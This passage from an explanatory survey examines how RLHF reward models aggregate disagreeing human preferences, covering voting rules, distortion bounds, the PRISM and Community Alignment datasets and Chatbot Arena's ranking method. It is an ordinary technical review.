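The theorem also assumes that training can set each response's score freely, but a real reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies scores that are weighted sums of fixed features of the response. With such scores, training can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a case with six responses in which some choice of weights would respect every majority,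 but training returns different weights. This happens because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, so those with the largest effect on the loss can override a unanimous preference. Developers usually train the features as well, which gives the model more freedom. The Borda ranking is best understood as what training would reach with unlimited data and a fully flexible model.

Annotators may also disagree because they followed different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who the annotator was or which criterion they applied. They tested its effect on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which people judged some responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite criterion so that the prompt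 would not reveal which one was used. The trained reward models then scored pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher in 52% of pairs, compared with 4% for one trained only on harmlessness and 25% for one trained on the mixture.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each response. The distribution tends to be wide where the two criteria conflict. Ranking responses by the low end of the distribution cut the 25% to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68% to 66%. They did not train a chatbot with these scores, so the result applies only to the reward model's rankings. It shows that developers can detect some disagreement before they average over it.

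### One annotator per comparison

A later result appears to contradict the Borda theorem. Xiao and colleagues proved in 2025 that RLHF follows pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison, according to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026). Much real data, including most of InstructGPT's, was collected this way.

The two results are compatible because one concerns the majority of the recorded labels and the other concerns the majority of the population. When only one person labels a pair, the recorded share is either 0 or 1, and the "majority" is that person's choice. A Borda score calculated from such labels is the share of rivals that a response beat, so a response that won all its recorded comparisons ranks first. Training then follows the majority of the labels, even though most of the population can prefer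 the other response.

In the example, suppose a developer picks one annotator at random for each of the three pairs. B wins both of its comparisons 39% of the time, A 26% and C 10%. In the remaining 25% of cases, the labels form a cycle. Training that follows the labels will therefore put B first more often than A, although most people prefer A to B. A reward model trained on many similar prompts averages over many such draws, which moves its ranking closer to the population's Borda ranking. The Borda theorem is the more relevant of the two for a claim about a population.

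Developers can get a true majority rule by collecting several labels for each pair and keeping only the majority's choice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that many prominent projects do this, treating the minority's votes as noise. Training then ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority contests they win (the Copeland rule). In the example, recording "A wins" instead of "51% prefer A" moves A from second place to first, with the same annotators and training formula.

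### Which pairs annotators see

The theorem's other condition is that annotators compare all pairs equally often. Suppose they compare A with B and A with C, but never B with C. The model can then fit both percentages exactly by scoring A 0.04 above each rival, so A ranks first. B loses its lead, even though nobody's preferences have changed, because the data no longer include its wins over C. This result is fragile, since A ranks first only if annotators compare B with C less than once for every 28 times they compare each of the other pairs.

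*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which DPO, which trains without a reward model, prefers the worse of two responses even with unlimited comparisons. There are two equally common types of user, and the two responses have average utilities of 5 and 4.5. DPO prefers the better response when a third response makes up 2% of the responses that annotators see, but prefers the worse one when the third makes up 4%.

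Shirali and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the four possible answers as competing responses and estimated how much each political group valued each one. The third answer on the scale had the highest Borda score, although it was no group's first choice, while "not at all likely" had the highest average utility. A moderate change in how often each answer appeared in comparisons changed the Borda winner. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because the survey asked people about their own plans, not which answer they would like to read. But it shows that opinions in a real population can be divided enough for Borda score and average utility to pick different winners.

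Language models make the mix of pairs hard to control. A model may phrase the same answer in dozens of ways, and each version counts as a separate opponent. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, who give less weight to responses with many near-copies. Developers then have to decide how similar two responses must be to count as near-copies, and this decision affects the scores too.

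The estimand of a reward model therefore includes the population of responses that each response is compared with. InstructGPT came close to meeting the theorem's condition, because its labelers ranked whole sets of responses. Most of those responses came from OpenAI's own models, so a high score meant that labelers tended to prefer the response over what those models usually wrote.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

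Average utility is harder to estimate, even with ideal sampling. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations. In one, half the people gain 3 units of utility from choosing a response over its alternative and half lose 1, so the average gain is 1. In the other, half gain 1 and half lose 3, so the average loss is 1. Both populations split 50–50 between the two responses, so no method can distinguish them from their choices alone.

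If people waver, their choices do carry some information about how much they care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model of their own:

P(person prefers a to b) = σ(β × (u(a) − u(b)))

Here u is the person's utility, between 0 and 1, and β measures how consistently people choose. If someone choosing between the best and worst possible responses would pick the worst in 1% of cases, β is about 4.6.

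Wavering of this kind would change the outcome of the worked example. With β at 4.6, about 52% of choices favour C over A and 51% favour C over B, so C wins on majority rule and Borda score as well as on average utility. This happens because the 51% of people who like A best prefer it only slightly, so many of their choices cancel out, while the 20% who love C pick it almost every time.

Gölz and colleagues measure how badly a method can still fail by its distortion, which is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst possible population. They show that if each person contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below this value when there are many responses:

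(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

At β = 4.6 this is about 2.34. The proof uses a small minority that assigns utility 1 to one special response and 0 to all others. The majority assigns a tiny utility to every response except the special one. With the right group sizes, every comparison splits evenly, so no method can do better than guessing which response is special. The comparisons don't reflect the full strength of the minority's preference because σ flattens out, so a preference ten times as strong doesn't produce ten times as large a lead in the choices.

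Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound exactly. The goal is a model whose responses no rival model would beat more than half the time on average, and the method does not use scores to find it. In practice, developers approximate this by having a model compete against versions of itself. If one response beats every other by majority, and there is no penalty for drifting from the starting model, Nash learning always gives that response. If majorities form a cycle, it gives a mixture of responses.

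RLHF does worse. Without the drift penalty, its distortion is at least about β when β is large, and at most the square of the value above, or 5.5 at β = 4.6. With the penalty, it can grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues show this with an example of three responses: a popular one that the majority loves, a tolerable one that the majority likes a little, and a niche one that only a tiny minority likes. Nearly all the comparisons involve the popular response. The niche response has a few devoted supporters, so it does slightly better against the popular response than the tolerable one does and gets a higher score. If the starting model almost never produces the popular response, the penalty keeps it rare. Training then moves the model from the tolerable response to the niche one, which is useless to almost everyone. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's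 distortion has no upper limit.

These are worst cases, and the exponential one requires comparison data very different from the starting model's own output. Gölz and colleagues leave open how RLHF performs when the two match, which is closer to how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. Nash learning has the better guarantee, but it isn't better for every population. When everyone in the worked example chooses consistently, Nash learning gives A, with an average utility of 0.182, while RLHF without a penalty gives B, with 0.209. Gölz and colleagues note that their results also apply to public model rankings that use the same Bradley–Terry formula.

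### The sign estimator

*The Sign Estimator* attempts to recover average utility with a small change to standard training. It argues that standard training instead recovers a weighted average of people's utilities, assuming that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features and that the differences between paired responses follow a normal distribution. A person's weight is the average, over pairs, of q(1 − q), where q is their chance of picking the first response. This quantity is 0.25 when the person is equally likely to pick either response, and about 0.01 when they would make the same choice 99 times in 100. People with strong preferences therefore have less influence than they would in an unweighted average of utilities.

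The proposed remedy, the sign estimator, ignores the size of the predicted preference. Standard training penalises a model according to the probability it gave to the annotator's choice. The sign estimator counts only whether the annotator's chosen response scored higher, and fits scores to match as many choices as possible.

To connect this count to average utility, the method requires people's utilities to be symmetric around the average. For everyone who likes a response more than average by some amount, someone else must like it less by the same amount. The response with the higher average utility then also gets more than half the choices. A normal distribution of tastes, which economists often assume, meets this condition.

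The researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 "digital twins", each simulating a real American based on that person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each twin was to prefer one response to the other in 43,834 pairs, and the researchers fitted a utility function to each twin. They then checked how well each method recovered the average of those functions from individual choices. The angle between the estimated and true averages fell from 63° with standard training to 41° with the sign estimator, and the share of pairs ranked differently from the true average fell from 12% to 8%. The sign estimator also did better than a method that sorts users into groups and fits a reward model to each group.

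These twins did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method tolerates some departure from it. But the twins are one language model's imitations of people, and real annotators may disagree in more lopsided ways. A later version, for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, adds tests on real human-feedback datasets, where the sign estimator predicts preferences more accurately than standard training. These tests are useful evidence about predicting choices, but they can't confirm that the method recovers average utility, because nobody has measured the utilities of the people in those datasets.

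The sign estimator fails on the kind of case that motivates it, where 70% mildly favour an option and 30% strongly oppose it. Suppose the 70% gain 1 and the 30% lose 3, and everyone chooses with the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1. The share of choices in favour is 0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−3), or 52.6%, but the average utility is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. Standard training recommends the option, and so does the sign estimator, because most choices favour it. A larger loss for the 30% would not change this, because the option would still get 51.2% of choices even if they never chose it.

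The population in this case is lopsided, so the symmetry assumption doesn't hold and the method's guarantee doesn't apply. An and colleagues list the same counting objective as a form of the Kemeny rule, a voting method that picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements with individual comparisons. In the first example, where choices are consistent, it ranks A first, even though A has the lowest average utility. The sign estimator is in effect a majority rule, which matches average utility when tastes are symmetrical. A developer who uses it to support a claim about average utility should give some reason to believe that tastes are symmetrical.

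### Which summary measure to aim for

None of these rules is correct for every purpose, and they all assume that a label records a preference the annotator really holds.

The Borda score has merits, even though RLHF uses it by accident. In the example, B is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 49% of people and C of 51%. For a chatbot that has to give everyone the same answer, a response that few people dislike is a sensible goal. The score can also be calculated from comparisons alone, and a small group with extreme preferences can't dominate it. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it matches average utility when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response.

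However, Borda can favour mediocre responses. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally large groups judging summaries. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries win on Borda score but have the lowest average utility. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests this could help explain why some models feel like "the safe average", which people might otherwise attribute to safety training.

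Borda scores also reward strategic answers. If 30 of the 51% who like A best pretended to like B least, A would overtake B. If all 51% did so, C would win, which is the result they like least.

Majority rule fits the ordinary meaning of "most people prefer this". It needs no information about strength of preference, and its result for two responses doesn't depend on which others annotators saw. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues for a rule of this kind with an example in which five people choose a colour. Three put blue first, but Borda picks red by 7 points to 6. Defenders of Borda could answer that the other two put blue last and nobody puts red last. A more serious objection to majority rule is that a minority can lose every time, however much it has at stake.

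Average utility takes those stakes into account. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal award for low-income students. Training on their votes teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out. This spares the majority a minor annoyance but may leave poorer students without the information they need to afford college. Average utility is the natural measure for a developer who wants to know whether a model does people good overall.

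Average utility is also the most demanding estimand. It requires a common scale for different people's utilities, and someone who chooses consistently may have strong preferences or may just be decisive. A few people with very strong preferences can also determine the result, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. Richer data would help, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each annotator instead of one can be enough to work out the mix of preferences in a population. Shirali and colleagues use such linked comparisons to partly correct DPO. A developer who might want to estimate average utility should therefore record which labels came from the same person.

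MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, sorts annotators into groups by their choices, fits a reward model to each group, and trains the language model to maximize the lowest of the groups' expected rewards. This protects a group however small it is, which suits cases where a bad response could seriously harm a few people. In the example, B and C tie because each leaves its worst-off group with a utility of 0.1. A mixture of one third A, one half B and one sixth C does better, giving every group about 0.217.

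Shirali and colleagues object that comparisons can't establish which group is worst off. Adding 0.1 to all of one group's utilities would not change any of its choices. But if the 51% get the extra 0.1, C becomes the best single response for the worst-off group, and if the 20% get it, B does. The ranking by average utility stays the same in both cases. The objection would not apply if a developer could independently measure how well a response served each group, such as whether students found the financial aid they needed.

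The remaining option is to match the spread of preferences instead of picking a winner. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes "population-proportional alignment", in which the model's responses reflect the share of people who hold each preference. In the example, the model would give A about 51% of the time, B 29% and C 20%. Standard training doesn't match these shares. If the starting model produces the three responses equally often and the drift penalty has strength τ = 1, the trained model gives B 47% of the time, A 32% and C 20%. At τ = 0.1, it gives B 98% of the time. This narrowing is known as preference collapse, and its extent depends on τ, which developers choose for other reasons. Proportional responses suit requests such as story ideas, where variety is valuable and no answer is correct, but on a factual question the model would repeat a common mistake as often as people believe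 it.

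## PRISM and Community Alignment: changing who is asked and what they compare

Any rule for combining preferences can only combine the ones in the data, which depend on who took part and which responses they could choose between. Two public datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, show how much both factors matter. PRISM drew on a wider range of people than earlier datasets, and Community Alignment also widened the range of responses.

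### PRISM: people from 75 countries

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) describes feedback from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, recruited through Prolific in late 2023. Participants filled in a survey about their background and values, and the researchers then asked them to hold six conversations with chatbots. Two could be about anything, two were about something important to the participant, and two were about something that people in their community disagree on. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100, and then continued with the model they had rated highest. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations, each linked to a profile of the participant. Unlike InstructGPT's labelers, these participants judged answers to their own questions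 and had no guidelines on what makes an answer good.

PRISM matched its samples in the United States and Britain to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere it ran separate studies in 33 countries, with quotas that gave each region of the world similar numbers of participants. This is sensible for finding differences between regions, but an average over all 1,500 participants doesn't describe any population outside the study.

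Kirk and colleagues first examined whether different people raise different topics. Software sorted 70% of the opening messages into 22 topics. The researchers then estimated how the chance of raising each topic varied with gender, age, birth region, ethnicity and religion, holding the type of conversation fixed. Of these associations, 11% were statistically significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. But people of all backgrounds also asked many of the same questions. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. Even when people asked the same thing, they differed over which answers they liked.

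The second case study compared model rankings between groups, using 6,669 conversations with 1,246 participants. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall. A small Llama model from Meta fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Rankings also changed with the subject of conversation. Anthropic's Claude 2 did well in open-ended conversations but poorly on controversial subjects, while Zephyr, a small open model, did the opposite. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because a regional group can be small. Results from random samples of 100 participants were too noisy to clearly separate the top ten models.

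In its third case study, PRISM simulates a developer who lets a sample of people choose one model for everyone. It draws random samples of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the census-matched groups, and samples of 100 containing only men, only white people or only people aged 45 and over. Each sample picks the model it rated highest on average. PRISM then measures how well that model serves the whole population and the people left out, using the model's average rating and how often people rated its answers above the others they saw.

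Smaller samples of people were more likely to choose a worse model. In the American data, models chosen by samples of men served the population less well than those chosen by representative samples of the same size. Models chosen by samples of white people served the population as a whole slightly better than those chosen by representative samples, but served non-white people worse. A developer who looked only at the overall average would therefore have preferred to ask only white people.

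No model was most people's favourite. The most popular one in the American data had a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice among the answers they saw, compared with the 25% expected if four models were equally good.

PRISM's participants were all English speakers who did paid tasks online, and 99% of the text is in English. They were more likely to be white, educated and Western than the world's population, and even the American and British samples didn't fully match the census. PRISM also instructed the models to limit answers to 50 words, so that length would not affect the ratings or tire the participants. The ratings therefore provide little evidence about who would have preferred a long, detailed answer.

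### How far rankings shift in newer data

Larger studies from 2026 give better evidence on rankings. Petrova and colleagues, who had over 15 times as many participants as PRISM, found that a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Their statistical model pulls each group's result towards the overall average unless the data clearly support a difference, which makes differences due to chance less likely. However, many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a very small difference in preferences could move a model several places.

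*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) found larger shifts between languages in about 89,000 votes from LMArena. The ranks of the top five models in individual language families differed from their overall ranks by 5 to 14 places on average. Grok 4, one of those five, came last of 52 models in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew. But the analysis includes groups with as few as 50 votes, fewer than the number of models, so the most extreme ranks should be treated with caution.

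### Preferences that no response expresses

Recruiting more varied people does not help if all the responses they compare are alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, a religious annotator can only pick the least unsatisfying. That choice might show a preference for warmth or brevity, but it cannot show a preference for a religious reply, however many religious annotators are recruited.

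To measure the problem, the researchers surveyed 15,000 adults through the polling company YouGov, with nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips, and chose from four responses to each. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers selected the other three so that two expressed opposing sets of values and one balanced them. Their analysis used two scales from research on cultural differences. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance and individual autonomy.

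In all five countries, people's choices varied widely on both scales. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the scales. In English, nearly all the models scored as secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of people's scores were within the models' range.

The 41% probably overstates the mismatch, because it leaves out every time someone chose the default answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time and Indians 35%, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The default was usually secular or self-expressive, so many people were content with what models already write. Including these choices moved scores towards self-expression, but a significant share of people in every country still leaned towards survival values. Most of the variation was within countries rather than between them, so adding countries to a sample would not have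 been enough to capture it.

Developers usually get several responses by running a model repeatedly with some randomness, which changes the wording more than the values. When a user admitted to procrastinating and wanted to chat, GPT-4o began all four of its replies with "Of course!". Zhang and colleagues instead had a model write four responses at once, instructing it that they should "represent diverse values". One of GPT-4o's replies then suggested spending five minutes on the task. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. Averaged over models, the share of four-response sets with at least one response expressing traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and for survival values it rose from 30% to 53%.

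They also tested whether this affects training, using GPT-4o to simulate an annotator who always chose the response closest to a given value. For traditional values, they trained the larger of two Llama models with DPO and compared it with the original. When trained on ordinary responses from one model, the Llama model gave the more traditional answer in 50% of comparisons, so it had not learned the preference. Training on PRISM's original responses, from 21 models, raised this to 53%, and training on deliberately varied responses from a single model raised it to 82%. The simulated annotator had the same preference each time, so the difference came from the responses. The experiment covers only the two scales, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is weaker evidence about other kinds of preference.

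They used the method to build Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons. It differs from PRISM in most parts of the population attribute:

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 online workers born in 75 countries | 3,603 paid annotators in five countries |
| Language | 99% English | 34% English |
| Prompts | Written by participants, most of them on values or controversies | Some set by the researchers, others written by annotators |
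| Opening responses | Up to four, from different models, limited to 50 words | One default response and three written to differ in values, all from Llama 3.3 |
| Variable | Rating from 1 to 100 | Choice of one response from four |
| People per prompt | One | At least ten for 2,582 of the prompts |

The varied responses in Community Alignment make it easier to learn what people want, but a chatbot would not normally write them. A win rate calculated from the dataset therefore describes choices among unusually different responses. A developer who wants to know how often users would prefer one finished model to another still needs comparisons of the responses those models actually give.

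### Re-weighting a sample

A sample that does not match the target population can still be useful if the researchers know who is in it. Suppose one group prefers a new model to the old one 60% of the time, and another group prefers it 30% of the time. If 80% of the sample comes from the first group, the new model appears to win:

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%

If the two groups are equally large in the target population, it loses there:

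0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 30% = 45%

Researchers can get the second figure from the first sample by weighting each person by their group's share of the target population divided by its share of the sample. Each member of the first group gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each member of the second gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted result is less precise because a fifth of the participants carry half of the total weight. With 1,000 people making one choice each, the margin of error grows from about 3.0 to 3.6 percentage points.

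Re-weighting only works if every group in the target population appears in the sample and the researchers know how large each group is. The hardest condition to check is that participants have the same preferences, on average, as others in their group. Suppose the second group is people over 55, and those who do paid tasks online prefer the new model 30% of the time, but over-55s as a whole prefer it only 20% of the time. Re-weighting would still give 45% instead of the correct 40%, and researchers could not detect the error from the sample.

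Zhang and colleagues' experience suggests that this worry is realistic. Annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call, and many finished late or not at all. Those who finished were probably more comfortable with technology than other people their age. All annotators also needed some English to read the instructions. The researchers selected subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity but could not balance education. In the American subset, only about 9% had no education beyond secondary school, far below the share among American adults.

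Petrova and colleagues re-weighted their results to match the American and British populations. For each model, they estimated an overall skill and an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group, then averaged the adjustments using census shares:

population score = overall skill + (1/√3) × (average age adjustment + average ethnicity adjustment + average politics adjustment)

This requires only the size of each group, not the size of every combination, such as young Hispanic Democrats. But it assumes that the adjustments add up, so being over 55 changes a person's preferences by the same amount whatever their politics. It also cannot correct for education or gender, which the model does not include.

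LMArena's data allow much less. As Khalaf and colleagues point out, its voters are anonymous, and the language of the prompt is the only available sign of which group they belong to. A researcher could give Polish and English votes equal weight, but could not correct for an excess of young voters.

Researchers also have to decide which population to match. YouGov aimed to represent all adults in each country, whereas the recruiters for Community Alignment aimed to match people who use generative AI. The second target suits a claim about customer satisfaction, but it leaves out people who avoid chatbots because they dislike the responses. Populations also change over time. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) simulated annotators with the values of the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, and showed that the mix of annotators could substantially affect which response won. The simulation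 does not measure how fast real preferences change, but it is a reason to specify the date of the target population.

### When people judge only their own prompts

Weights can correct for who took part, but not for which prompts each person judged. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats a prompt and its two responses as a treatment and the person's choice as the outcome. In a drug trial, random assignment makes patients on the drug similar to those on placebo. People who write their own prompts in effect choose their own treatment, so those who judge one kind of response may differ from those who judge another.

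Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about more specialised topics than other people and also prefer more technical answers. A reward model trained on their choices could learn that technical answers suit specialised questions. A patient newly diagnosed with a rare disease might then ask about it and get an answer written for doctors. This is confounding, because the data do not show whether the preference for technical answers came from the question or from the person asking it.

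Recording who is an expert would help only if some experts ask everyday questions and some non-experts ask specialised ones. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this condition overlap. They tested its importance on the relabelled HH-RLHF data from Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiment, varying how often the criterion (helpfulness or harmlessness) matched the type of prompt. Their reward models received the criterion as an input. When criterion and prompt type always matched in training, three designs all predicted just under 55% of choices correctly on mismatched prompts, where guessing would get 50%. Accuracy rose as the researchers added mismatched examples, and it rose further in designs that first summarised the text without using the criterion and then scored it by that criterion.

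They describe randomly allocating prompts and responses across a representative population as the gold standard, but the right design depends on the estimand. If the claim is that people like a model's answers to their own questions, then people's own prompts are the correct population, and random allocation would replace them with questions many would never ask. Confounding becomes a problem when developers use the data to predict how people would judge responses to other prompts. A reward model that gives each response one score for everyone makes such a prediction whenever it scores a response for a new user.

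Letting participants choose their own topics complicates comparisons between groups. Participants did so in the study by Petrova and colleagues, so age groups may have ranked models differently partly because they talked about different things. PRISM's results suggest that topics don't fully explain the differences, since people disagreed even when they asked the same question. Community Alignment allows a more direct check, because at least ten people judged the same responses to each of its shared prompts.

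### Representative samples, experts and affected groups

A claim about what a population prefers calls for a representative sample. But developers also use annotators to judge whether a response is accurate or safe, and the average member of the public may not know. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the choice of annotators should depend on why their judgments count. Annotators who extend the designers' judgments to more cases should be likely to agree with the designers, which is roughly how OpenAI screened InstructGPT's labelers. Annotators who provide evidence about a fact should have the relevant knowledge. Annotators with authority to decide how a model behaves should be a random or representative sample of the population, because their authority comes from representing it.

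How to interpret disagreement between annotators also depends on why they were asked. Two doctors who disagree about a drug dose cannot both be right, so low agreement is a sign of poor data, and removing annotators who often disagree with the rest would improve it. But when two members of the public disagree about whether a joke is offensive, both may be reporting their views accurately, and removing such annotators would distort the data.

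*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) gives some evidence in favour of experts. It compared experts and crowdworkers as judges of how well replies in a conversation showed empathy. In 48% of the conversations with a reply that the median expert considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the reply validated the other person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. The paper suggests crowdworkers lacked nuance or paid too little attention to context. This is good evidence that experts apply a definition of empathy more consistently, but weaker evidence about how the replies would make people feel, because experts may share a professional standard that the person receiving the reply does not.

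The people most affected by a response may know things that neither experts nor the general public do. Kirk and colleagues argue this about people's knowledge of their own communities' needs. If the people affected are a small group, a representative sample gives them little influence. A group that makes up 1% of the population would supply about ten people in a sample of 1,000, so its own win rate would have a margin of error of roughly 30 percentage points. Survey researchers therefore recruit extra members of small groups, then give each of them less weight in the overall figure. A developer who did the same could report reliable results for the group and for the whole population.

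Coyne recommends splitting the annotation task into separate qualities and choosing suitable people for each. For a medical chatbot, doctors could judge whether an answer is correct, and patients could judge whether it is clear and considerate. Each judgment would then have its own target population. The developer would still have to decide how to score an answer that doctors consider correct but patients cannot follow.

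## Chatbot Arena: a ranking by volunteers on their own prompts

PRISM's participants judged answers to their own questions, but the researchers had to pay them and recruited only 1,500. Chatbot Arena collects similar judgments from anyone who visits its website. It began in 2023 as a PhD research project at the University of California, Berkeley, became a company called LMArena, and was renamed Arena in January 2026. At that time, it reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had ranked 427 models on text conversations using 9,241,799 votes. It has separate rankings for images, video, web development and agents.

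The company makes its money by selling evaluations to businesses, including the laboratories whose models it ranks. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put this revenue at $100 million a year.

### From votes to scores

A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two models, labelled only A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation with both before voting for A, B, a tie, or "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the ranking, and visitors can vote as often as they like.

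Since March 2026, Arena has also collected votes by turning 10% of single-model chat sessions into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) explains that these votes have counted since 12 May, that they never include ties, and that the prompts tend to be longer, harder and more often about coding. These visitors came to use a chatbot rather than compare two, so including their votes may bring the ranking closer to everyday use. But scores from before and after May 2026 are based on different mixes of prompts.

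Arena fits the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes, with one score for each model instead of one for each response. It stretches the scale so that a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one:

expected win rate of the higher-scoring model = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Large-looking gaps can correspond to modest differences in preference:

| Text ranking, 22 November 2026 | Gap in points | Expected win rate of the first model |
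|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (1,527) and Gemini 4 Argon (1,520), first and second | 7 | 51.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 (1,502), eighth | 25 | 53.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and DeepSeek-V4-Flash (1,436) | 91 | 62.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Granite 4.1 8B (1,305), a small IBM model | 222 | 78.2% |

The formula has no term for ties, so these percentages are not quite shares of votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that 18.7% of about 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". A common convention counts either kind of vote as half a win for each model. Under that convention, if such votes were still as frequent, a win rate of 53.6% would mean that Gemini 4 Carbon got about 36% of the votes and Claude Fable 5.2 about 29%, with the rest going to neither.

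*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) questions what a draw means in rankings of this kind. A draw would count as evidence that two models are equally good whether both answered an easy question correctly or both gave useless answers to a hard one. The scores only compare the models with each other, so they don't show whether people find any of them good enough.

Chen and colleagues compared votes on the same pairs of unchanged models at different dates. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, among both returning visitors and newcomers. In fourteen pairs with enough votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But when visitors picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the 2024 data as at the start. People had become harder to please, but they hadn't changed their minds about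 which model was better. This supports using comparisons to rank models, but a developer can't cite a rising score as evidence that more users are satisfied.

Each score also has a margin of error. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly summary of the rankings, showed Claude Fable 5 leading in early September 2026 with 1507 ± 5 from 27,189 votes, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 1505 ± 4 from 72,099. Beside each model, Arena publishes a "rank spread", the range of places it could hold given all the models' margins, and treats models with overlapping spreads as tied. The margins account for the limited number of votes, but not for any difference between the voters and the people a reader cares about.

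### Whose votes and which prompts

Arena describes its voters as AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but publishes no breakdown that would allow re-weighting by age or education.

The ranking also averages over votes and not over people. Chen and colleagues found that the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes they studied. Suppose those voters preferred model A to model B 70% of the time, and everyone else preferred it 48% of the time. A would win the vote:

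0.22 × 70% + 0.78 × 48% = 52.8%

If each person counted equally, the model would lose with 48.2%. The real concentration of votes is uncertain because Chen and colleagues had to identify voters by network address. Everyone in an office could count as one voter, and someone who votes from home and work could count as two.

Visitors choose the prompts too, and their interests differ from the public's. One third of the votes concern software and IT, and some prompts are attempts to test or identify the models. Arena removes conversations in which a visitor tries to identify the model (less than 4% of votes), and since September 2025 it has removed votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. It also limits the number of votes it counts on the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. This prevents a few stock questions from dominating the ranking,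 but it changes the population from prompts as people send them to something closer to a list of distinct prompts.

Leaving without voting is the main intercurrent event. In early 2026 the site had 60 million conversations a month, over six times the total number of votes in the text ranking by the previous November. Many of those conversations were ordinary chats or requests for images, so the figure doesn't show how many people abandoned a comparison. If visitors leave when both answers bore them, the ranking reflects preferences only for comparisons where someone cared enough to vote.

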